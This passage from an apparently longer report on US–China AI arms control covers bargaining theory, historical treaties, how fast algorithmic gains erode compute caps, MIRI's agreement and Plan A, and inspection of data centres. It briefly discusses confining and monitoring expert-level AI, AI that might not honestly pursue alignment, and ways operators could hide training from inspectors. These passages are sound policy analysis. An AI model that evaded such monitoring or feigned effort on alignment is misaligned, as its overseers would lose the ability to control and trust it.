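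New evidence can make two countries disagree when they previously agreed. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, imagine six equally likely states of the world, in two of which A would win a war. Each country's private information narrows the six to three, but not the same three. A wins in one state of each set, so both countries put A's chance at one in three. Both then learn that a particular state, which only B had considered possible, is false. B now puts A's chance at one in two, while A still puts it at one in three. The release of a new AI model could likewise lead two governments to disagree if each had seen different unpublished results beforehand.

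Fey and Ramsay intended the example as a criticism. They think theorists should derive conflicting beliefs from differences in information, since assuming them amounts to saying that nations fight because they disagree. Smith and Stam answer that assuming conflicting beliefs is a useful way to study how rational actors settle such disagreements. The dispute matters to negotiators because the remedy depends on why the two sides disagree. Sharing evidence should eventually help if American and Chinese officials disagree about AI because they have seen different evidence, but if they would disagree even after seeing all of it, only events can bring their views together.

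A state can also learn from how its rival behaves. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay argue that two rational states cannot go to war merely because each is too optimistic, since each should take the other's willingness to fight as a sign that it has misjudged its own odds. A decision to race for AI is harder to interpret than a willingness to fight, because the rival may be confident of winning, may think the technology is safe, or may only be afraid of being left behind.

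The effect of uncertainty also depends on what a government is unsure about. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, find that doubt about a rival's costs of fighting may do little harm to negotiations, while doubt about its strength makes a guaranteed peace much harder to achieve. One reason is that a rival's strength also changes what a government can itself expect from war. In AI, the economic growth China would lose by pausing mainly affects China, but how close a Chinese laboratory is to superintelligence also affects America's prospects. A laboratory's private discovery that its systems were becoming impossible to control would affect them too.

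### The missile gap: a question that a camera could answer

In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have about 100 one year later and 500 within two or three years. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. By September it had dropped to 10 to 25, and the true number of deployed missiles was four.

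The Corona satellite was the main reason for the correction. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. As coverage improved, analysts found that most of the suspected missile sites did not exist. The United States continued its build-up anyway and had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967.

Talks on freezing the superpowers' missiles failed in 1964, but the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972 because satellites by then let each side check the other without asking for inspections (Coe and Vaynman, 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). Missiles had also become easier to distinguish from civilian rockets. By the 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos at isolated ranges, while civilian rockets used launch centres above ground (Vaynman and Volpe, *Dual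 Use Deception*).

A satellite can find a large data centre, so part of this success might carry over to AI. But in 1961 analysts only had to count missiles that already existed. Photographs could not show how many the Soviet Union would build by the end of the decade, and after greatly overestimating the number of Soviet missiles, American analysts went on to underestimate it.

### Battleships: the race moved to what the treaty left free

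The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the parties stopped building capital ships for ten years.

The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain that capital ships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers would reveal any serious cheating while rivals still had time to respond. The British Admiralty considered inspection unnecessary for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. Spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, but these did not matter much.

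The Washington Naval Treaty held each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many a navy could have, so the powers competed by building many cruisers at the permitted maximum. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap. The system held down spending on large warships for over a decade, until political change in Japan and Germany ended it in the mid-1930s.

The admirals who accepted these limits mostly agreed that battleships decided wars at sea. Carrier warfare in the Pacific after 1941 proved them wrong, but the agreement worked while it lasted because they had all made the same mistake. AI rivals have no such common measure of strength. If one government thinks chips decide the race and the other thinks algorithms do, they will value the same compute cap very differently.

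The powers also discussed limits on aircraft and armies in the same period but agreed on none. Factories that made commercial aeroplanes could switch to military ones, and conscription could turn civilians into soldiers. An AI chip is as easy to count as a ship, but it is more like a civilian aeroplane in that its owner can usually switch it from serving customers to training models.

### Germs: a ban without checks

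The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

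The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because its officials doubted their military value. A government that does not want a weapon gives up little by banning it and can accept a treaty it cannot verify. Governments that doubt AI will become very powerful might sign a weak agreement for the same reason, but any party that privately expected more from the technology would then be tempted to break it.

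Sverdlovsk is also a reason not to rely on AI's danger to its owner as a restraint. The Soviet programme killed Soviet citizens, and the government kept it going. Fear of a technology restrains a state only if its leaders believe the danger is large and that their own precautions cannot contain it, and the people who run secret programmes tend to be confident in their precautions.

### When inspections reveal too much

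The Soviet programme might have been visible to inspectors with enough access, which raises the question of why states so rarely grant it. Coe and Vaynman answer with a model in which state B could arm in secret and state A could respond by arming or attacking. Under an agreement, A rewards B for holding back. Leaving out the discount that both sides apply to later gains, B will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

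Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is what the effort costs. S is what the agreement saves the two sides together compared with a return to arming, and G is how much more B gets from succeeding than from being caught. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

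With the invented values S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, A must be able to detect a secret effort about 31% of the time if the effort has a 20% chance of success, and about 92% of the time if it has a 40% chance.

B can raise τ by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, some agreement would always be possible, however fast B could arm and however much it could gain. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a violation immediately and could respond at least as well as it could without an agreement. In an appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

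Inspections can also expose weaknesses that a state wants to hide. In the 1930s Britain opposed inspection of its forces because visitors would discover how few weapons it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement is possible only if inspections reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

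The trade-off depends on the details of the inspection. In the early 1980s the United States proposed to inspect any Soviet missile facility at any time, then realised it could not accept the same inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 succeeded with narrower access. At one production plant, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing how permitted missiles worked.

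The most valuable AI secrets may be inside the buildings that inspectors need to visit. A data centre can hold a company's newest model and the software that trained it, and a rival that copied either would partly catch up without doing its own training run. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms own the sites and the press already reports on them. These conditions fit American AI better than Chinese AI, so the United States might again ask for more inspection than its rival will accept, as it often did with the Soviet Union.

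Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that both states know every value in it except whether B is arming. With AI, the states would disagree about several of these values. B's temptation to cheat depends on B's beliefs, which A can only guess. In the example above, if B thinks a covert project has a 20% chance of success, a 31% chance of detection is enough to deter it from cheating. If A thinks B's estimate is 40%, A will insist on a 92% chance of detection. B, which sees little to gain from cheating, may then take A's demands for access as a cover for espionage.

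### Is AI in arms control's dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They assessed 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems fall in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", which includes drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since the 1970s, space technology. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems.

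Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because inspectors at a plant that makes reactor fuel learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, even though the plant can also make material for bombs. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but raised no concern about military secrets beyond it. Satellites moved into the dead zone in the 1970s, when spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

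Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and predict that controls on it will fail even when people understand the technology better. They argue that military and civilian AI would look alike from outside, and that governments will not let rivals examine algorithms that many other systems use. They suggest agreements that forbid certain actions instead, and accept that these allow a response only after the damage is done. This approach is a poor fit for superintelligence, because a single serious violation might leave no chance to respond.

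Coe and Vaynman's argument is strongest against a ban on military uses of AI. A limit on all large training runs would cover both military and civilian work, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They mention a similar possibility for the years between the wars, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, and needed far less inspection. The obvious objection was the cost to the civilian economy. A broad compute cap would also reduce the need for inspection at a cost to the civilian economy, and that cost is greatest for a government that expects AI to bring large economic benefits and little danger. Inspectors would still need to see inside data centres, so the secrecy problem would remain.

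### Suspicion of a hidden project

Failure to verify can lead to war as well as more arming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own decision to invest in arms. If rivals can see that decision, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and peace holds. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons only once it has them. A rival that foresees this may attack without conclusive evidence.

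Iraq is the standard example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet in 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that they continued. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies relied almost entirely on assumption, because Iraq had previously hidden its work so well that a lack of evidence did not show the programmes had stopped. Debs and Monteiro doubt that any inspection could have proved the weapons did not exist. Coe and Vaynman disagree, arguing that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site for much less than the war cost. In their view, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections because he feared for his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

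A government that suspected a rival of running a covert AI project would be in a similar position. The better the rival could hide a data centre, the less a failed search would reassure the government. The government might then consider sabotage or a military strike, even if the rival had kept its promises.

AI adds a route to power that Debs and Monteiro's argument does not cover. Threats work by deterring a decision, but permitted research might produce a sudden jump in capability that neither side foresaw, giving a state a dangerous advantage even if it kept every promise.

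### Is the difference only one of degree?

Arms control has also had to deal with weapons that did not yet exist or that nobody fully understood. The United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, and each Minuteman III could carry three. Two years later, SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, so both superpowers could add thousands of them without breaking the freeze. A compute cap would have the same weakness if better algorithms gradually let developers do more with the same amount of compute. Both sides still found SALT I useful enough to keep negotiating.

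Missile defence was even more uncertain. An effective system might have made hundreds of missiles worthless, and experts disagreed about whether anyone could build one. The superpowers still signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, which allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration combined the aims of disarmament, stability and American advantage in the negotiations. People who disagreed about the treaty's purpose could therefore support the same text, and rivals might also accept limits on AI for different reasons.

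Uncertainty about the future may even calm a rivalry, because a state that is unsure whether its rival will overtake it has less reason to attack now. Models of preventive war usually assume that states foresee how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the older models predict. The calming effect depends on what states infer from those capabilities, and slow progress in the past will not reassure a government that expects AI to start improving itself.

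Vaynman and Volpe likewise doubt that technological uncertainty is the main obstacle to arms control. States have failed to limit some weapons they understood well, and agreements can include provisions for adapting to surprises.

The most direct comparison is Mauricio Baker's 2023 study *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. It reviews how verification worked in three types of nuclear agreement and applies the lessons to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. It concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed. These preparations are substantial, because engineers would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once leaders wanted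 to.

Baker's comparison is good evidence that states could verify a rule about chips, but it does not show what the rule should be. When the superpowers argued about multiple warheads, engineers on both sides could calculate how many silos a given number of warheads of known yield and accuracy would destroy. AI negotiators cannot similarly calculate how much compute is dangerous. Two governments could agree on exactly how many chips each has while one considers the number harmless and the other catastrophic.

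## What could be limited, and how long would a limit hold?

Negotiators who cannot calculate how much compute is dangerous still have to choose something to limit. They could restrict the size of training runs, the stock of chips, what the chips do, what models can do, or the research behind them. Two groups have published full designs that combine these limits very differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal to halt AI progress, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China let AI advance slowly to about the level of the best human experts and delay superintelligence until 2040.

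### What each kind of limit would stop

A cap on the size of a training run stops developers from building larger models, which has been the main way to make models more capable. Because the cap is a number, it leaves the parties less to argue about than a ban on "dangerous" AI would. Scher and colleagues compare it to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But developers can still find better training methods and keep using their existing models. The leader loses the most, because it gives up the advantage of being able to afford the largest runs.

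A limit on the stock of chips goes further, because developers need chips for experiments, for training and for running the finished models. It also slows a breakout, a sudden or secret advance that gives one side a lead before the other can respond. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Dismantling them would also mean losing most of the benefits of current and future AI. A milder version restricts only how many chips factories produce, or how much compute each party may add. The parties then have to share out the quota. Plan A does this through trading and uses the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo.

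Governments could also let everyone keep their chips but forbid some uses. The simplest rule would allow inference but ban training, so people would keep their existing AI services but nobody could build a new model. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing inference. But the rule would also block training a new model to diagnose disease, or retraining an old one to fix a security flaw.

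A limit on what models can do most directly addresses what governments worry about, and it restricts them little until a model approaches the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit, but they settled for one on compute because a model's abilities are so hard to predict that a developer might find out only after training that it had broken the rule. Testing a model at several points during training would help if its abilities rise gradually and the tests are reliable. METR's three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol are a reason to doubt the tests.

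Only limits on research stop people from learning to do more with the same compute. They are also the most intrusive limits, because a government has to tell scientists what they may not study or publish. A rival will also find it hard to check that the scientists have obeyed. The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain facts about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered them, even in a private company. Scher and colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider restrictions on AI research unavoidable.

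### How better methods wear down a cap

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP, a level that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed, at a time when the largest run has used 5×10^26 FLOP. The larger run used 50 times as much compute. If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor g each year, then after t years a run at the cap achieves what used to take g^t times as much compute. It catches up with the larger run when g^t = 50, and in general

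t = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly gain).

The table gives the result for this cap and for one ten times lower.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap of 10^25 FLOP (ratio 50) | Cap of 10^24 FLOP (ratio 500) |
|---|---|---|
| **3x** | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| **6x** | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| **16x** | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| **60x** | 1.0 year | 1.5 years |

Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3x per year, from 2024 work by Ho and colleagues. How long a limit holds depends heavily on this rate. Lowering the cap tenfold adds about two years at 3x, but only seven months at 60x.

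Any estimate of the rate depends on what the researcher counts as equal capability. Researchers who compare how well models predict text will miss improvements from later stages of training, such as practice at solving problems. Those who compare benchmark scores will catch these improvements, but will also count any training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years, or 4x a year. That figure includes falling hardware prices, which make a forbidden run more affordable but do not weaken a cap set in FLOP.

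Copying a capability is also easier than reaching it first. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, so the compute needed to match an existing system may fall much faster than the compute needed to surpass it. The faster rate applies while models trained under the cap are catching up with existing ones. Once they have caught up, they have no stronger model to learn from, and progress should slow.

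Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3x a year. Inspectors enforcing a cap would have little warning of such a jump. Methods that do not rely on today's deep learning might need far less compute still.

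### Would the gains continue?

These rates come from years in which companies spent more on compute every year and used it to test new methods. An agreement that stopped large experiments might slow the gains as well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this possibility. It treats the length of task that AI can complete as a product of training compute and algorithms, and assumes that better algorithms come from investment in compute. Since task length and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it concludes that their growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth in compute would also halve the growth in task length.

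If Whitfill and colleagues are right, a cap could hold much longer than the table suggests. If efficiency improved 1.5x a year, a run at 10^25 FLOP would need almost ten years to match one at 5×10^26, and at 1.2x it would need more than 21. But when two things have grown together at constant rates, we cannot tell from the record what would happen to one if the other stopped. Whitfill and colleagues offer only limited experimental evidence, and their model excludes by assumption the case that worries many people most, in which AI systems improve their own software without more chips.

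Some gains might also disappear under a low cap because they only work at large scale. A participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan puts this share at about 90% of algorithmic progress, but gives no evidence there. A person who worked on the plan favours a variant in which governments restrict the supply of chips without restricting work on algorithms, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This variant relies on the same link between compute and discovery.

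### Reinforcement learning and inference

A cap on training compute was easier to define when developers did nearly all their training in one long run. They now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take much more compute than the adjustments do, so a cap that counts only the adjustments can leave out most of the compute. Even if the cap also counts the attempts, a developer could evade it by producing them in advance, declaring that work as ordinary inference, and training on the saved results.

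MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training, along with any other process that optimises a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds). It also sets a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. Any such limit has to specify whether it applies to each round of training or to the total, since ten rounds of 10^23 FLOP add up to 10^24.

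Developers can also get better results from a finished model without changing it, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies and choosing the best answer. A training cap leaves plenty of compute for this. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs roughly 2×10^11 FLOP to generate one token, a fragment of a word. The compute for a 5×10^26 FLOP training run could therefore generate 2.5×10^15 tokens, or about 300,000 for every person alive.

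How long the cap lasts depends mostly on whether some of those tokens would contain better training algorithms. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to advance superintelligence much. They warned that if AI became able to automate its own development, an agreement would also have to control inference, with more invasive checks. The fourfold speed-up in Anthropic's April 2026 survey suggests that their judgement quickly became outdated. Models frozen at their late-2026 level would already be useful in AI research, so the efficiency gains might continue even if no one trained anything larger.

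### MIRI's agreement: stop before an unknown line

MIRI's draft of November 2025 bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An international technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The technical body can allow larger runs for specific purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. MIRI's summary of May 2026 keeps the same thresholds.

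Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to move into a declared and monitored facility. Under realistic but optimistic conditions, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training requires approval, and two years to perform 10^24, the level at which it is banned. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the first threshold, but reaching the second would be impractical.

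The agreement restricts research on three things: general-purpose training methods that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body decides which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. People can keep using existing AI, and factories can keep making chips under supervision.

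The cluster limit shows why Scher and colleagues insist on the research ban. If efficiency rose by 3x a year, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 H100 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three to guard against the same capability. After four years the limit would be a fifth of one H100, which some home computers can match. The training cap of 10^24 FLOP also leaves a thin margin, though Scher and colleagues say it provides a buffer against progress in algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much compute to train, so at 3x a year a run at the cap would match it after one year.

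Scher and colleagues set the cap so low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they consider an overshoot far worse than lost benefits. They accept that the agreement would give up useful AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. It would last until researchers had built a record, over years, of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough.

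### Plan A: climb slowly, then wait

*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. If governments did nothing, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Under the deal, the world first stops all new training, probably by allowing chips to do only inference, while negotiators work out the rest. In the early 2030s, companies start training again under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise simultaneously and at the same rate. Around 2035, they stop at systems comparable to the best human experts. They use very large numbers of these systems to work on alignment and much else, then build superintelligence in 2040.

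Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but is not one of its listed authors, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan stops advancing AI capability at that level. Even if engineers have not made the expert-level systems trustworthy by then, they could still confine them to secure data centres and have people and other AI systems watch everything they do. He does not expect this to work on a superintelligence. The limit would have to be set accurately, because the AI Futures Project assumes that, without a deal, AI would go from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months.

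Plan A also reverses MIRI's treatment of chips. It holds back better algorithms and lets capability rise mainly through more compute, partly because a government can destroy a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm. Companies have to reveal their methods, which Kokotajlo described in Axios' *First look* as "everything but the model weights" (the trained parameters). Looking for a breakthrough becomes less profitable because competitors would get it too, but any hidden project could also read about it.

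Tom Davidson, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, objects to the plan's build-up of chips. Under the plan, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down, the parties would resume the race with some 10,000 times the compute they had when they paused, and software could then improve much faster. MIRI's draft guards against this by letting the two governments limit annual chip production.

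| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **New general-purpose models** | None above 10^24 FLOP | Up to the level of top human experts, after an initial halt |
| **Chips** | Tracked, with possible limits on production | Tracked, with a very large increase |
| **Research on algorithms** | Much of it banned | Open to everyone, with bans on unsafe kinds |
| **Length** | Until alignment is solved, possibly decades | About eleven years, from 2029 to 2040 |
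| **Belief about danger** | It could begin at any point above today's AI | People can contain AI up to expert level, but not far beyond |

The two groups agree that superintelligence could come soon and that nobody can yet make it safe, but they disagree about how to use the time. *Introducing Plan A* argues that a long halt would probably fail because treaties collapse (the last American–Russian limits on strategic nuclear weapons expired in 2026), a hidden project would have longer to succeed, and better chips and algorithms would eventually put dangerous training within reach of small laboratories. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that expert-level AI might be unable to solve alignment, or might not be honestly trying to. The AI Futures Project accepts much of this, and says a longer halt would be the better choice for anyone who expects the deal to be stable and thinks more capable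 AI would add little to safety.

A government that doubts superintelligence is near would give up much more under MIRI's cap than under Plan A's ceiling. MIRI's cap would bind on the first day, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. After the initial halt, Plan A's ceiling would demand little of such a government, like a pause that waits for a trigger. If AI levelled off below the ceiling, the ceiling would never bind, but MIRI's agreement would still have held back every improvement up to the point where AI levelled off. But a government that fears AI well short of expert level would get much less protection from Plan A than from MIRI's agreement.

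### Who can change the number?

Under MIRI's agreement, the technical body tests models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP to measure how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. The body can adjust the thresholds, but the United States and China can each veto a change. If delay would be dangerous, the body's director can tighten the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. The parties also hold a review conference every three years. If efficiency triples each year, it rises 27-fold between conferences.

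When the two governments can't agree on changing a limit, the type of limit determines which of them benefits. Under a fixed FLOP cap, models still become more capable if research continues, so the government that sees little danger only has to veto each reduction. Under a capability ceiling that both governments must agree to raise, the worried government can refuse, and capability stays where it is. Each government therefore has a reason to argue for the type of limit that favours it when talks fail, wherever the limit is initially set.

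The parties could avoid repeated votes by agreeing in advance that the cap will fall every year unless both decide otherwise. If they divide it by 3 each year and efficiency rises by 3x, the capability of a run at the cap stays constant. If efficiency rises by 6x, the effective compute of a run at the cap still doubles each year, and it closes a 50-fold gap in about 5.6 years, instead of 2.2 under a fixed cap. If efficiency hardly rises, the cap rules out more and more of the capability that the parties meant to allow, and the government that wanted a looser limit will want to renegotiate.

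A falling cap also eventually becomes hard to enforce. A cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls by a factor of 3 a year reaches 10^22 in a little over six years, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in a week. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. To keep capability down for longer, governments would have to slow efficiency gains by restricting research or limiting the chips researchers have for experiments.

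## Can inspectors check what declared data centres are doing?

Suppose a treaty allows inference and bans training, as Plan A would in its opening stage. A government reports that one of its data centres, with 100,000 H100 chips, ran only inference last month. Its rival wants to confirm this, but the government wants to keep its models and customers' data secret. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a plan by the start-up Lucid Computing for testing verification equipment, uses almost the same claim as an example.

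Inspectors visiting a data centre would see the same chips, cables and cooling whether it was training models or running them. Baker and colleagues therefore ask inspectors to establish that a known data centre did the reported work as described and that its chips did no other work. Neither check covers chips in a data centre that the government never declared.

### Following one claim through a check

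Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how such a check could work from start to finish. It assumes that the operator and its government may be cheating together, and that the inspectors may be trying to steal the operator's secrets.

The operator first declares its chips, and inspectors visit to count them and check how they are connected. For inference, technicians can group the chips into units of a few hundred and run all of each unit's outside traffic through monitored cables. Guards and cameras watch the building, and sensors pick up radio or sound signals that could carry data out without passing through the cables.

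Inspectors then fit a network tap to each monitored cable. The tap copies the passing data and turns each stretch of it into a hash, a short code that changes completely if the data changes even slightly. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data, so only the hashes leave the building. The operator stores the data, along with a list of what each stretch contained, such as the answer to a customer's question. If the operator later alters the stored data, it will no longer match the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap that both sides could rely on without having to trust the same processor.

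Weeks later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into a few isolated computers inside the data centre. These computers hash the data again to confirm that it is the original, then run the reported model on the reported inputs and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If the answers match and the model is on an approved list, the sampled work was inference, and the inspectors learn little more than that it passed.

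Training would fail this test because it changes the model. The computers can reproduce an inference answer from a fixed model and a prompt, and even a million-token prompt takes up only about 2 megabytes. To reproduce a step late in a training run, they would need the partly trained model from that point, which for a large model is terabytes of data and would not match anything on the approved list.

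An operator fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data does not match the hash. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate such cases.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks inspectors could verify, now or soon, how much compute a party has and how it divides that compute between training and inference. Cankaya considers these totals too coarse to expose a determined cheat, and so wants a record detailed enough to identify every run of a model.

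### How many samples are enough?

If the operator has misreported a share p of its work segments, and inspectors check n segments at random, they find at least one false report with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of segments are false, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false segment. If 0.1% are false, the chance falls to about 26%.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% is false | Chance of detection if 0.1% is false |
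|---|---|---|
| **100** | 63% | 10% |
| **300** | 95% | 26% |
| **1,000** | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| **3,000** | Almost 100% | 95% |

These figures do not depend on the size of the data centre, so sampling takes little work even at a very large one. But 1% of a large data centre's compute is still a lot. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours, and 1% of that is 720,000. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, this is enough for about 2.7×10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the size at which MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs.

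A more patient cheat might misuse only 0.1% of the chip-hours. If it could combine this scattered work into one training run, it would pass MIRI's limit in just under four months. Inspectors who made 300 new checks a month would have about a 70% chance of finding some of the misuse by the end of the fourth month. With 3,000 checks a month, they would almost certainly find some.

Cankaya argues that inspections can deter cheating without making it impossible, because a party that wants to stay in the agreement must avoid being caught even once. Cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. The loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, but nearly four times as large if it is 26%.

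The formula holds only if the operator commits to its records before learning which ones the inspectors will choose, and if checking a false segment always exposes it. It also gives every segment equal weight. If an operator could report a whole training run as one segment among a million, 300 checks would miss it 99.97% of the time, so inspectors should sample in proportion to chip-hours. Because inspectors sample only from the record, no number of checks would find work that was left out of it.

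### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" as a way to deal with unrecorded work. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors confirm that the register is correct, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. If the example data centre accounts for 71 million of its 72 million chip-hours, the missing million is enough for about 3.7×10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Repairs and idle time will always leave some gap, so the parties have to decide how large a gap they can accept.

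A chip can also be busy without being fully used. While generating text, it spends much of its time fetching data from memory and often uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity. An operator might try to fit hidden work into the spare capacity. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors estimate how efficiently the reported work should run, then compare that estimate with power meter readings.

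Power readings are too imprecise to verify what a data centre of this size is doing. Lucid Computing aims to estimate compute from power to within 10%. In the example data centre, a consistent 10% error could conceal 7.2 million chip-hours, or 2.7×10^25 FLOP. Operators can also manipulate the readings. In an online discussion of Plan A's proposed checks in the summer of 2026, one participant described having an AI system train a small neural network so that a graph of the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man. Scher and Thiergart had already judged that inspectors would struggle to tell what a chip was doing from its power use alone, though temporary access to the code might make this feasible.

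Inspectors can also limit hidden work by wiping the chips' memory. They fill it with random data and then ask for pieces of it back under a tight deadline, which the operator can meet only if the data is there. A hidden training run would lose its progress with every wipe. Cankaya estimates that wiping a unit's working memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its disks several hours.

### Slowing the cables instead of reading them

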